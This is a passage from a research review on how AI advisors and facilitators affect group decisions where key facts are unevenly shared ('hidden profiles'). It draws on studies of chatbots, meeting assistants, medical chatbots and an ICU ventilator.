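The people in the conversation can't easily notice what the AI leaves out. According to *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user can't tell "a dropped item from one that was never relevant". But an AI that mentions everything that might matter can overwhelm or mislead people, which Kaur and colleagues also warn against. They want AI systems to take more initiative, but only within limits that depend on what the system understands and what its role allows.

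The last premise concerns the facts that the AI does mention. Zercher and colleagues suggest that people may be even more sceptical of a fact that comes from an AI alone than of one that comes from a single person. When Joan mentions something that only she knows, the others can at least ask where she heard it and consider how reliable she usually is. Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, and users can't see what a claim is based on, so an unfamiliar fact can look like an error. A fully informed advisor largely avoids this problem, because somebody in the room has also read each fact it states.

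Most of this could change, because developers can train models differently, and Li and colleagues found that instructing a model to disclose more can change what it says. Changing the model does less to help people confirm a fact that only the AI has, because their ability to confirm it depends on what they know.

### The example with an AI in the group

The table compares these proposals using the sampling model from the previous section. As before, each person mentions each fact they know with probability p = 0.4. The last column gives the chance that everyone in the group ends up knowing more merits of A than of B.

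| Group | Merits of B mentioned, on average | Merits of A mentioned, on average | Chance that everyone counts more for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, no AI | 3.14 | 2.4 | 4% |
| Three people and a fully informed AI, also with p = 0.4 | 3.48 | 3.84 | 30% |
| Three people and a facilitator who raises p to 0.6 | 3.74 | 3.6 | 23% |
| Two people and a partly informed AI that recites all it has | 4 | 3.6 | 41% |
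| Two people and a partly informed AI that states only what they lack | 2.56 | 3.6 | 41% |
| Two people and a partly informed AI that nobody asks | 2.56 | 1.6 | 0% |

With a fully informed AI, two members can mention each merit of A, so each merit has a 1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64 chance of coming up, and on average 6 × 0.64 = 3.84 of them do. Four members can mention each merit of B, so on average 4 × (1 - 0.6^4) = 3.48 of those come up. A now leads even though the AI is no more talkative than anyone else. An AI that recited everything would bring out all ten merits.

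The facilitator gets people to say much more, but B still leads because they also say more about B. If the facilitator could raise p to 0.6 for the unshared facts alone, A would lead by 3.6 to 3.14. An AI that can work out who knows what is appealing because it could draw out those facts selectively.

In the last three rows, the AI has taken Joan's place. If it recites its whole sheet, all four of B's merits come up, but only two of A's are certain to. Ruth and Omar add 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 more on average, so B leads by 4 to 3.6. If the AI leaves out what the others already know, B's merits come up only when Ruth or Omar mentions them, and A leads by 3.6 to 2.56. The chance in the last column is the same either way, because Ruth and Omar learn nothing from hearing B's merits again. Each needs to hear just one more merit of A from the other, and the probability that both do is 0.64^2, or 41%. This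 figure is higher than in the other rows partly because there are only two people to persuade. Reciting everything therefore does harm only if people are swayed by the balance of what they hear, or if it uses up time they needed for their own facts.

If nobody asks the AI and it volunteers nothing, Ruth and Omar can tell each other everything they know and still count four merits on each side. The same happens if the AI speaks and they dismiss what it says. The 41% figure applies only if they believe the AI.

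### Where the views disagree

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions that experiments can address.

- Does the AI volunteer what it knows, meaning does it state relevant facts that nobody asked for? If it doesn't, a partly informed advisor is useful only to teams that think to ask. *ProactBench* (2026) tests a related ability by slipping a telling detail into an ordinary request and scoring whether the model responds to the need it implies. In a broader test of teamwork by Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, the leading models usually acted on a need that nobody had assigned to them, while many weaker ones seldom did.
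- Do teams use facts that only the AI has? Zercher and colleagues found better decisions with the fully informed Alex but not with the partly informed one.
- Does facilitation improve decisions, or only the discussion? Córdova and colleagues found more correct choices, while Alsobay and colleagues found more sharing without a significant effect on the choice. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), people who were dividing money among charities preferred having a facilitator, although it did not significantly increase agreement.
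- Do language models neglect unshared facts themselves? Anyone who expects the AI to correct the group's bias has to assume that it doesn't have the same bias, or pick it up from a conversation that is mostly about B.
- Does the AI displace what people would have said? Yan and Gurkan's ripple effect implies the opposite, but Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, found that exposure to an AI changes how people talk to one another and what they pay attention to, which could work in either direction. In the example, suppose the partly informed AI recites its facts and Ruth and Omar leave more of the talking to it, so that their p falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The chance that both come to favour A then drops from 41% to 13%.

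## Does the advisor say what nobody asked about?

When an AI takes Joan's place, it alone knows two of A's merits, and Ruth and Omar have no reason to ask about merits they have never heard of. For the AI to surface one of them anyway, three conditions have to hold:

- The model can produce the fact, so a direct question would get the right answer.
- Something prompts it to speak, either a question or its own judgement that the group needs the fact.
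- It speaks in time, while the fact can still change the decision.

Most tests of language models check only whether the model can produce an answer when asked a complete question. In hidden-profile experiments, the AI can easily produce the facts because the experimenter writes them into its instructions. The open questions are whether and when the conversation prompts the AI to share them.

### When people have to do the asking

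Someone who asks a chatbot about symptoms is in a similar position to Ruth. The person can say what hurts, the model can identify which details matter, and the right answer requires both. Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested such pairs on medical scenarios with 1,298 members of the public in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), the three models in the study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when they worked from curated descriptions. When people had to describe the problem in conversation, the figure fell below 34.5%, no better than the control group's.

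Even if every correct answer in those conversations came from the chatbot, its ability to name the condition led to a correct answer at most 36% of the time (34.5/94.9). The true figure is probably lower, because some people would have found the answer without help.

The result measures what people concluded at the end, so it doesn't show whether information failed to surface or surfaced and wasn't used. A user may have left out the symptom that mattered, so the right condition never came up. Or the model may have listed that condition among several and the user picked another. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, attribute the drop largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from users. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* places more of the responsibility on how developers train the models, arguing that the model "had the knowledge to ask" but no objective that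 would make it do so. Both can be true, because people can't be expected to know which details a doctor would want, and only the model is there to ask for them.

The gap also appears outside medicine. *ChatBench* (2025) compared people answering benchmark questions alone, people answering with an AI, and the AI answering alone. In some comparisons, people with an AI did better than people without one but worse than the AI by itself. When the models worked alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. When people used them, the difference shrank to 9 points for those who went straight to the AI and 5 points for those who first tried the question themselves. An AI's accuracy on a question also correlated only weakly (.26 and .27) with how much it improved people's answers to that question.

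All these models are several generations old. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six newer ones, including GPT-5.3 Instant, on 60 written cases in which the model had to judge how urgently someone needed care. When the cases read like ordinary messages from patients, the models were right 84.7% of the time if the message included objective data and 72.6% if it described only symptoms. For GPT-5.3 Instant, the figures were 82.5% and 65.8%. The test involved no conversation, so it doesn't repeat the Oxford experiment, and a doctor would also find the shorter messages harder. But it suggests that newer models can't fully make up for what a person leaves out.

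One remedy is to have the AI ask the questions. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers compared the lists with diagnoses that some participants had received from a clinician. The versions that asked for more information were about 28% more accurate on average. Those that used standard medical questions were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for those that chose their own, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

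This large study of people with real symptoms scored the AI's list and not what the users came to believe, so it shows that questions bring out useful facts but not whether people then draw the right conclusion. Users do seem willing to answer. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres et al., 2025) reports four studies with 163 people in total, in which participants valued a chatbot that asked for context even when it delayed its answer for several turns.

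An interview like this gets facts out of the person. When the AI has the missing fact, the person has to ask for it or the AI has to volunteer it.

### Leading a team of AI followers

Some people are much better than others at getting facts out of an AI. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) asked 249 people to lead teams through a type of hidden profile. Each person led six teams of three humans and six of three GPT-4o agents. In one puzzle, the team had to identify a rare fish and the virus that had infected it.

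Every member, including the leader, had eight clues, four of which everyone had. Some clues ruled out an answer, while others were true but irrelevant. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to gather the clues and then divide 100 points among five possible answers to each question. Sometimes the full set of clues still left two or more answers equally likely, and the leader had to recognise this.

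Good leaders, those one standard deviation above average, solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for leaders one standard deviation below. The weaker leaders' answers were close to what someone would give after learning nothing from the team. Differences between leaders explained 50% of the variation in results with human followers and 57% with AI followers. So even when a team of AI systems had the right clues, the leader didn't always get the information or make sense of it.

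Good leaders asked more questions and said "we" and "us" more often, and their teams took more turns in the conversation, but they didn't write more words than other leaders. This fits the idea that an advisor's facts come out in response to specific questions, but the number of questions accounted for only about 2% of the variation in leadership scores, and the number of turns for 3% to 4%. All five communication measures together accounted for 14% with human followers and 8% with AI followers. The analysis was also exploratory, and leaders may ask more questions because they can tell what is missing from a puzzle.

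Leaders who did well with AI followers generally did well with people too. The correlation between their two scores was .67, or .81 after Weidmann and colleagues corrected for measurement error. When they also controlled for skill at the puzzles, fluid intelligence and typing speed, the corrected correlation was .69. Getting information out of an AI team apparently uses much the same social skills as getting it out of a human team.

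The correlation doesn't mean that AI followers were as forthcoming as human ones. If every AI follower had volunteered half as much as a person would, the same leaders could still have ranked highest. Some leaders said that strong human followers were better at filtering information and that they occasionally suggested how to approach the puzzle. A leader's positive tone went with better results in human teams, but the link was much weaker with AI. These results are useful mainly for studying the person who asks. How much an AI volunteers is a separate question, and it depends partly on how its makers set it up.

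### What makes an assistant speak

An assistant in a group can speak only when someone addresses it, on a fixed schedule, or whenever it judges that it has something worth saying.

Claude Meetings, which Anthropic announced in November 2026, joins a video call as a virtual participant. According to *Itt a meetingek eminens résztvevője, a Claude Meetings* (2026), a report by the Hungarian technology news outlet HWSW, it follows the discussion and can answer questions about it, much like Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. Claude Meetings' main novelty is that it starts on tasks during the meeting, such as drawing up a project plan or schedule. Taking this initiative is different from telling people that they have overlooked something, though a plan that included the overlooked fact could have the same effect if everyone read it before deciding. At launch, the service was in beta, worked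 only in Google Meet, and was available to customers on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans.

The "chatbot" in Yan and Gurkan's 2023 experiment posted facts on a fixed schedule. The researchers operated it themselves, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Teams of four met on Zoom and had 15 minutes to rank five new energy drinks by likely profit. Each member had 14 of the 25 facts on a sheet they could keep but not show to the others. The chatbot posted three critical facts in the chat, two minutes apart, starting either at the beginning of the discussion or halfway through. It didn't respond to anything the members said, and they knew it wouldn't.

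The 47 teams could score up to 12 points. Those that got the facts early averaged 8.24, compared with 6.54 for those that got them late. The published test statistic is F = 38.06, but the averages and the spread of scores imply a value of about 5.4. If timing had no effect, a gap this large between the average scores would arise by chance about one time in forty, so the result is less certain than the published statistic suggests.

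Yan and Gurkan's evidence for the ripple effect they propose is indirect. In the first half of the discussion, the teams that already had the chatbot used more analytical language than the others, scoring 30.3 against 22.6 on a scale of 1 to 99. But the scores come from software that measures style and doesn't count facts, and they didn't differ reliably in the second half. Members of the teams that had the chatbot early also rated their teammates' information more highly, at 4.2 out of 5 against 3.8.

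A simpler explanation for the higher scores is that the early teams had more time to discuss the facts. They had all three with about 11 minutes left to talk, while the late teams got the last one with about three and a half minutes left. Every fact was also on at least one member's sheet, so the chatbot was repeating information that a team member could have provided. The experiment shows that hearing those facts sooner helped.

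### When the AI has to judge for itself

Developers want their models to volunteer information. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 asks its Claude models to share relevant information unless other considerations outweigh this. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, says that by default models shouldn't mislead users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the users' understanding.

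The two norms apply differently to a hidden profile. If the AI in Joan's place never mentions her two merits of A because nobody asked, it falls short of a default to share what is relevant, but it hasn't deliberately withheld anything or said anything false. To avoid this failure, it has to notice for itself that the others need the information.

*Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tries to do something similar in spoken meetings. The system reads a document before the meeting and compares it with what people say. One check looks for facts that the group is missing or has misstated, and another looks for signs that someone has already dealt with the problem. A fixed rule lets the system speak only if the problem lasts for a set number of turns, normally two, so that people have a chance to correct themselves first.

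The researchers tested it on computer-generated discussions of 180 research papers, in which they had planted gaps and errors.

| Planted event | Number | Jarvis responded | Response at least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone needs a fact that the paper contains | 1,800 | 91% | 97% |
| Someone misstates a fact and nobody corrects it | 720 | 77% | 95% |

When the speakers answered their own question or corrected their own mistake, Jarvis stayed silent 97% of the time. It also stayed silent in most of the cases it got wrong, missing 169 gaps and 166 errors but responding to the wrong point only 14 and 7 times, respectively. According to Oh and colleagues, it had the answer in each case they analysed but didn't give it. Usually the first check had found no problem. In 44 cases, Jarvis waited another turn to see whether an error would persist and then never came back to it.

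The researchers could have made Jarvis speak up more readily by removing the waiting rule and the check for corrections, but without them it interrupted 80% of the time before a speaker could fix their own mistake.

Jarvis also took part in 14 live meetings with 23 people, where the lead participant deliberately made false statements. Of its 164 interventions, 163 were at least partly correct, and 85% came within two turns of the problem. When asked to choose, participants preferred a version that raised its hand and waited for permission, and 21 of the 23 wanted to see the source on screen. Showing the source may help solve the problem of social validation, because it lets people check a fact that only the AI has read.

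However, Jarvis has an easier task than an advisor in a hidden profile. It treats a fact as missing when the people in the meeting need it and nobody has supplied it. In the test conversations, people showed that they needed a fact by asking one another a question, but Ruth and Omar have no question to ask. If Ruth says that A has only two merits, Jarvis could correct her. But if she says that she prefers B because of its four merits, her statement about B is true and doesn't show that she lacks information about A. Jarvis would most likely judge that the conversation was on track and stay silent. An advisor for hidden profiles would have to look for other problems, such as a group moving towards one option without having heard the case for the alternative.

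### Speaking too early

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, tested timing on its own by giving models the message and asking only when to send it. They had 89 people chat in groups of two to four, either about a research topic or to plan a trip or an event. Afterwards, participants wrote messages containing facts that would have helped, such as the price of a hotel. For each message, group members marked the ideal point in the conversation to send it and the range of points they found acceptable. They could also say that the message shouldn't appear at all, but did so in only 4% of their judgements. The participants had written the messages to be useful, so this doesn't show that people nearly always welcome interruptions.

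The researchers then gave 384 of these messages to 15 models. In the most realistic version of the test, the model saw the conversation one turn at a time and decided at each turn whether to send the message. A decision to send was final.

| Who chose the moment | Matched someone's ideal point | Fell within someone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, deciding turn by turn | 19.0% | 50.5% |
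| Models, able to see the next five turns | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, able to see the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| People from outside the group, deciding turn by turn | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

The models placed messages well when they could see how the conversation ended, but they tended to send them too early when deciding live. In 46.4% of cases, they sent the message before any participant would have found it acceptable, and in only 1.0% did they send it when it was too late for all of them. On average, participants placed messages about halfway through a conversation, while the models placed them about a quarter of the way through.

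The models' written reasoning helps to explain this. When they decided to speak, they cited the message's fit with the current topic in 92.8% of their justifications and considered whether to wait for a better moment in only 0.14%. The format also makes early mistakes likely, because a model's first yes is final. If the first acceptable moment comes after 20 turns, and the model has a 3% chance of wrongly saying yes at each of them, the chance that it speaks too early is 1 - 0.97^20, or 46%.

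Part of the problem is that the task is hard. People from outside the group were too early 39.7% of the time. Even with hindsight, participants all agreed on the ideal point for only 30% of messages, although 77% of messages had at least one point that everyone found acceptable. The best model configuration, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash with extended reasoning, matched someone's ideal point 32.8% of the time, more often than the people from outside the group did.

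Jarvis seems to have the opposite fault, but it had different instructions from the models that Wang and colleagues tested. Jarvis has to detect a problem before it has anything to report, and a rule then makes it wait, whereas those models already had a message to send. An AI in a hidden-profile task also starts with its facts ready, but it has to decide for itself which ones are worth sending.

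Speaking early may also do less harm in a hidden profile. Wang and colleagues measured when people wanted to hear something, but not whether hearing it improved a decision. In an open-ended chat about a trip, a hotel price is a distraction until someone brings up hotels. But when a group is choosing between A and B, every merit of A is relevant from the start, and waiting gives the group time to agree on B. In the energy-drink task, teams that received their facts at the start did better than teams that had to wait, even though nobody had asked for the facts.

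## Does a team use a fact that only the AI holds?

Even if the AI in Joan's place tells Ruth and Omar in time about the two merits of A that only it knows, they may leave those merits out of their decision. The most direct evidence on whether people use such facts comes from a single experiment, in which students chose an airline pilot with the help of the chatbot Alex.

### Choosing a pilot with Alex

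Zercher and colleagues analysed 215 students in 81 teams. Each team had to choose one of four candidates, Alpha, Beta, Gamma and Delta, who each had ten attributes. Gamma was the best choice, with seven merits and three faults. The others each had four merits and six faults.

There were three different fact sheets, each with 16 facts shared by all three and eight that appeared on neither of the others. The shared facts included all the merits of the wrong candidates and all of Gamma's faults, but only one of Gamma's merits.

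| Facts available | Gamma | Each other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| One sheet | 3 merits, 3 faults | 4 merits, 2 faults |
| Any two sheets | 5 merits, 3 faults | 4 merits, 4 faults |
| All three sheets | 7 merits, 3 faults | 4 merits, 6 faults |

Any two sheets are therefore enough to put Gamma ahead. But the students had to work from memory, and in a test before the discussion they recalled only about 10 of their 24 facts. They then talked face to face for up to half an hour. Everyone received €12, plus €3 if the team chose Gamma.

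The experiment had three arms. In the first, three students each had a different sheet and no AI. In the second, three students each had one of the same three sheets and could type questions to a fully informed Alex, which had all 40 facts and recommended Gamma. In the third, two students worked with a partly informed Alex, which had the remaining sheet and recommended one of the wrong candidates.

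| | People only | Fully informed AI | Partly informed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| Students per team | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Chose Gamma | 28.0% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Shared facts mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Unshared facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Decision matched Alex's advice | – | 79% | 41% |
| Trust in Alex (1 to 5) | – | 3.47 | 3.21 |

(In the middle column, "unshared" means that only one student had read the fact, although Alex had it too.)

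The fully informed Alex more than doubled the success rate. With the other version, the rate stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Teams in the middle column could have succeeded just by following Alex's advice. The 79% acceptance rate can't show whether they did, because the advice was correct, so a team that worked out the answer from the facts would also count as having accepted it. Comparing teams by whether they got Alex's complete list of facts gives better evidence. Of the 22 teams that got it, 18 chose Gamma, compared with one of the other six. This suggests that the list mattered, but teams chose what to ask, and those that requested everything may have been more careful in other ways.

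The pattern disappeared with the partly informed Alex. Five of the 22 teams that got its complete list chose Gamma, as did three of the six teams that didn't get the complete list.

### More discussion, no better decisions

Teams mentioned Alex's eight unshared facts more often when no student had them. Zercher and colleagues measured how often teams mentioned or repeated each fact, and divided the result by the number of students in the team. The score for these eight facts was 1.01 in teams with the partly informed Alex. In the other arms, where a student had the same facts, it was 0.45 with the fully informed Alex and 0.34 without an AI.

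Dividing by the number of students exaggerates the difference, because the teams with the partly informed Alex had two students instead of three. Without that division, each of the eight facts came up about 2.0 times per discussion with the partly informed Alex, 1.35 times with the fully informed one and once in the people-only teams. The AI's unshared facts still got the most attention. But the per-team counts don't support the published finding that teams with the partly informed Alex had the most intense discussions overall. They mentioned and repeated facts about as much as teams with the fully informed Alex.

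Some of this attention came from the student at the laptop, who often read Alex's messages aloud. Reading a fact aloud shares it with the group without anyone having to consider it. People can also adopt an AI's wording without believing what it says. In *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* (2024), 20 teams solved puzzles with a voice assistant that gave some of them misleading information. Teams adopted the assistant's terms even when they recognised that it was unhelpful and didn't trust it.

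If the students had believed and counted every fact that came up, more of them should have chosen Gamma. Suppose everyone knows the 16 shared facts, and a fraction f of the unshared facts comes up, spread evenly over the candidates. Gamma then has 1 + 6f merits and 3 faults, for a net score of 6f − 2. Each rival has 4 merits and 6f faults, for a net score of 4 − 6f. Gamma leads when f is more than one half.

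| | Share surfaced | Gamma's balance | Each rival's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 39% | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Partly informed AI | 58% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Fully informed AI | 79% | 2.7 | −0.7 |

On average, then, teams with the partly informed Alex heard enough to put Gamma slightly ahead. Many teams will not have heard enough, because the share varied a lot from team to team and Gamma had to beat all three rivals. Even so, the calculation predicts a success rate between those of the other two arms, but the actual rate was no higher than without an AI.

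All eight teams that succeeded with the partly informed Alex included a student who had preferred Gamma from the start. The published test statistic implies that 11 of the 28 teams had such a student, so 8 of those 11 succeeded. The pattern was similar in people-only teams, where 6 of the 11 with an initial supporter of Gamma succeeded, compared with one of the other 14. Initial support for Gamma made no reliable difference in teams with the fully informed Alex, the only version that led many teams to a candidate none of their members had initially favoured.

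However, the samples are small, so the difference between 28.0% and 28.6% has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points either way. The partly informed Alex could have had a useful or harmful effect that the experiment did not detect.

### Could the students confirm what Alex told them?

Zercher and colleagues suggest that a lack of social validation explains the result, with the students falling back on their initial preferences because nobody could vouch for the eight unshared facts that the partly informed Alex held. They found that these students trusted Alex less, asked it for advice more often and questioned its answers more. In the videos, students also often seemed more surprised by an unshared fact from Alex than by one from another student.

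The researchers present this as a possible explanation. The University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member* (2026), an article about the experiment, states as a rule that people trust information from an AI only if they can check it against their own knowledge, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

The difference in trust was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Students filled in the questionnaire after the discussion, so although low trust may have led them to ignore Alex's facts, a frustrating discussion may also have lowered their trust. Some questions asked whether Alex had good knowledge of the candidates or was like a real expert. The partly informed Alex had 24 of the 40 facts, so its lower score was partly an accurate judgment of what it knew.

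Alex's claims were not especially hard to check either. Both students had read 16 of the partly informed Alex's 24 facts (67%), while a student working with the fully informed Alex had read 24 of its 40 (60%). If the partly informed Alex got those 16 facts right, the students had a reason to believe the other eight.

The fully informed Alex had an advantage that this comparison leaves out, because each of the remaining facts had also been read by one student, who could vouch for it. Students recalled about 10 of the 24 facts, so that student would often have been unable to state the fact unprompted. Recognising a fact is easier than recalling it, so some students probably confirmed facts they had forgotten when Alex mentioned them. The published results don't show how often this happened.

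A related explanation is that students judged Alex by what it left out. The fully informed version's list included everything they remembered, but the partly informed version's list lacked eight facts that every student had read, including two merits of Gamma. A student who remembered one of these eight could see that Alex's information was incomplete, and might reasonably have put less weight on the facts it did list.

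The closest separate test comes from Yan and Gurkan, whose energy-drink teams received three facts from what they believed was a chatbot. Each fact was also on one member's sheet in some teams and on two members' sheets in others. The second copy should have made the facts easier to confirm. When the chatbot posted its facts early, teams with two copies averaged 9.2 out of 12, compared with 7.6 for teams with one. When it posted them late, the averages were 6.9 and 6.1. Together, these differences could be due to chance (p = .11).

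They would be hard to interpret even if they were larger, because the second person had a copy of everything on the first person's sheet, not just the chatbot's three facts, which made the whole task easier. When Yan and Gurkan asked members how valuable the chatbot's information was, the answers didn't differ reliably between the two kinds of team. At least one person always had each fact, so the experiment can't show how people treat facts that only an AI has.

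### Other explanations

Alex's facts came with bad advice. Zercher and colleagues adjusted the partly informed version's instructions until it recommended a specific candidate, and because its facts were incomplete, it recommended the wrong one. A student who knew good things about Gamma may have concluded that Alex was unreliable and dismissed its facts along with its recommendation.

Alternatively, the students may have trusted Alex's list too much. It was the only written record of the facts in the room, and it showed three merits and three faults for Gamma but four merits and two faults for every rival. Students who compared only the totals on the screen would have chosen wrongly even if they believed every word. To see that Gamma was the best choice, they had to add the facts they remembered to those on the list.

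We can't distinguish these two mistakes from the published figures. About 41% of the teams chose the candidate Alex recommended, but some of them would have preferred that candidate anyway. Every team that chose Gamma had to reject Alex's advice, so the teams overall would have done better to follow it less often, although Zercher and colleagues treat rejecting it as a sign that the collaboration went badly. A useful comparison would be the same Alex instructed to list its facts and recommend nobody.

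The teams also had different numbers of people, because Alex took a student's place in some of them. This kept the hidden profile the same but removed a person who could remember things, argue and notice mistakes.

This changes what the 28.6% means. If Alex takes Joan's place and the team does no worse, Alex has been about as useful as Joan. The people-only teams also failed to use much of what only one member knew, so equal success rates don't show that people value an AI's facts less than another person's. More facts surfaced with Alex and the decisions were no better, which is some sign that people do value them less, but two students may also be worse than three at turning facts into a decision. To settle this, researchers could compare Alex with a third student who keeps the same sheet and reads it out in full.

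Even when people supply the facts, sharing them may not improve the decision. Hsu (2026), in *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, added an AI to three-person online chats. When the AI only asked questions, groups revealed more unshared facts but made worse decisions than groups whose AI did not intervene. Hsu attributes the worse decisions to the effort of handling more information that nobody had combined. The students in the pilot experiment may have had the same difficulty, with one set of facts on a laptop and the rest in their heads.

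They also didn't know how much Alex knew. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* describes knowing who knows what as part of a team's memory, because people need it to combine their knowledge. The students had learned that each of them had some facts the others lacked, but all they knew about Alex was that it had information relevant to the decision. They had no reason to add to its list if they thought it was complete, and they couldn't tell how much was missing if they suspected it wasn't. If one sentence had explained that Alex had one of three sheets, they would have known to combine its facts with their own.

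Nobody knows whether that sentence would have helped, but the students did little to fill the gaps themselves. On average, each student suggested giving Alex facts 0.36 times and asking it for facts 0.88 times. The discussion was spoken, and Alex could take new facts into account only if someone typed them in, so it couldn't correct its recommendation when a student just mentioned a merit of Gamma out loud.

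Both versions of Alex ran on GPT-3.5, so the model's age can't by itself explain why one worked and the other didn't. But a current model might handle a partial set of facts much better. It could tell the students that it probably doesn't have all the facts, ask what they remember, and recalculate.

Results from Wu and colleagues suggest that the leading models can draw out at least some of the facts their teammates haven't shared. In one part of their benchmark, a scripted teammate has the deciding fact but doesn't recognize that it matters, and the model has to keep asking until the teammate reveals it. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of these tests on average, compared with 30% for models whose weights anyone can download. The teams contained only AI models and scripted characters, so the benchmark didn't test whether people would believe what a model told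 them.

No experiment that separates these explanations appears to have been published by early December 2026. In the most relevant newer experiments with people, the AI has a different role. Córdova and colleagues, for example, studied an AI facilitator that had no facts of its own. It is therefore unclear whether people would use a fact that only a current model has. It is also unclear whether Alex failed mainly because it was an AI, because it gave bad advice, or because the students didn't know what it knew.

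### When the whole team can look at the screen

An AI can also hold information that nobody remembers but anyone can look up. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) observed 45 four-person teams of intensive-care doctors and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital. Each team treated a simulated patient with a life-threatening condition such as septic shock or a collapsed lung.

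The AI was a ventilator that continuously adjusted itself to the patient's breathing. It couldn't join the conversation, so someone had to open tabs on its screen, read the data and look for patterns. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* calls for training clinicians to ask for such data, which may otherwise never come up.

In this study, though, the better teams did not consult the ventilator more often. Two doctors scored each team on the speed and accuracy of its diagnosis and the quality of its treatment, and the researchers split the teams at the middle score. The better teams consulted the ventilator 16.5 times per 20 minutes and the weaker ones 19.1 times, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

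The difference was in what happened next. Bienefeld and colleagues coded 9,850 events and checked which kinds tended to follow one another directly. The table gives their z-scores. A score above 1.96 means the second event followed the first more often than expected by chance, and one below −1.96 means it followed less often.

| Sequence | Better teams | Weaker teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consult the AI, then suggest a new diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
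| Consult the AI, then voice a doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Ask a colleague, then suggest a new diagnosis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Ask a colleague, then voice a doubt | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In the better teams, people who had just looked at the ventilator were more likely to propose a new explanation or contradict a colleague. In one example from the study, someone rejected a suggested diagnosis, pointing out that the ventilator showed breaths that were far too shallow and that there was no clear sound from the right lung. The AI's reading mattered because it fitted what the speaker had heard through a stethoscope.

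Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to disagree when they can point to a machine's data instead of relying on their own authority. That would make an AI useful for countering early agreement, but the researchers didn't ask people why they spoke up.

The scoring method may explain the low scores after questions to colleagues more simply than reluctance to disagree does. Only the next coded event counted, and one question to a colleague often leads to another. Reading a screen is silent, so after someone reads one, the next event is more likely to be a comment on what it shows.

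A rough comparison of the z-scores suggests that the difference between better and weaker teams in voicing doubts is larger than chance would produce, but that the difference in new diagnoses may not be. The study was also observational, so the doubts may not have caused the better treatment. Skilled clinicians are probably better both at treating patients and at noticing when a reading contradicts a diagnosis.

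It wasn't a hidden profile either, since the teams could have reached the right diagnosis without the ventilator. Still, the clinicians were in a much better position than Alex's students to judge the AI's output. Everyone could see the same screen and compare it with the patient. They also averaged almost three years' experience with this ventilator, while the students had at most half an hour with Alex.

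## Can an AI that knows none of the facts improve the decision?

The chatbot Alex and the intensive-care ventilator could both provide information. A facilitator that knows none of the facts can help only by changing what people tell each other or how they use what they hear. Two large experiments published in 2026 tested this in online text chats, where a language model followed the conversation and posted messages without knowing which option was best. Alsobay and colleagues found that groups mentioned more facts but chose no better, while Córdova and colleagues found that many more groups chose correctly.

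Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two experiments. With the AI, the share of groups choosing correctly fell by 9 percentage points in the first experiment (margin of error about 15 points either way) and rose by 24 points in the second (margin about 17). If facilitation had the same effect in both, results this far apart would occur less than 1% of the time.

### Choosing a host city

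Alsobay and colleagues asked groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host an event like the Olympics. There were ten facts about each city. Eldoron was the best choice, with seven merits and one fault. Myloria had five merits and three faults, and Cragnio had four of each. The other two facts about each city were neutral. Each member received a sheet with only some of the facts, and Myloria looked best on every sheet because it had three more merits than faults there, while Eldoron had only one or two more. Five of Eldoron's merits each appeared on only one member's sheet.

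The groups had ten minutes, and members could look at their sheets throughout, so forgetting can't explain what they left out. Some groups had no help, and others saw a message at the start encouraging everyone to share what they knew. A third set had a sixth participant as facilitator, and a fourth had OpenAI's GPT-4o. The human and AI facilitators had the same core instructions, which were to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. The AI posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

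| | No help | Message | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 70 | 71 | 70 | 70 |
| Extra facts mentioned, compared with no help | – | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| All five members mentioned a fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |
| Mentioned facts favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |

Only the AI reliably increased the number of facts that came up. The gain over no help was 0.61 standard deviations, which is moderate to large by the conventions of psychology. Members shared these extra facts without sending more messages. Most of the change seems to have come from the quietest people, because the AI raised the number of new facts from the member who contributed the fewest, but not from the member who contributed the most.

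The average AI facilitator also addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators, and almost a quarter of the human facilitators never did so. Some participants found being singled out useful, while others felt pressured.

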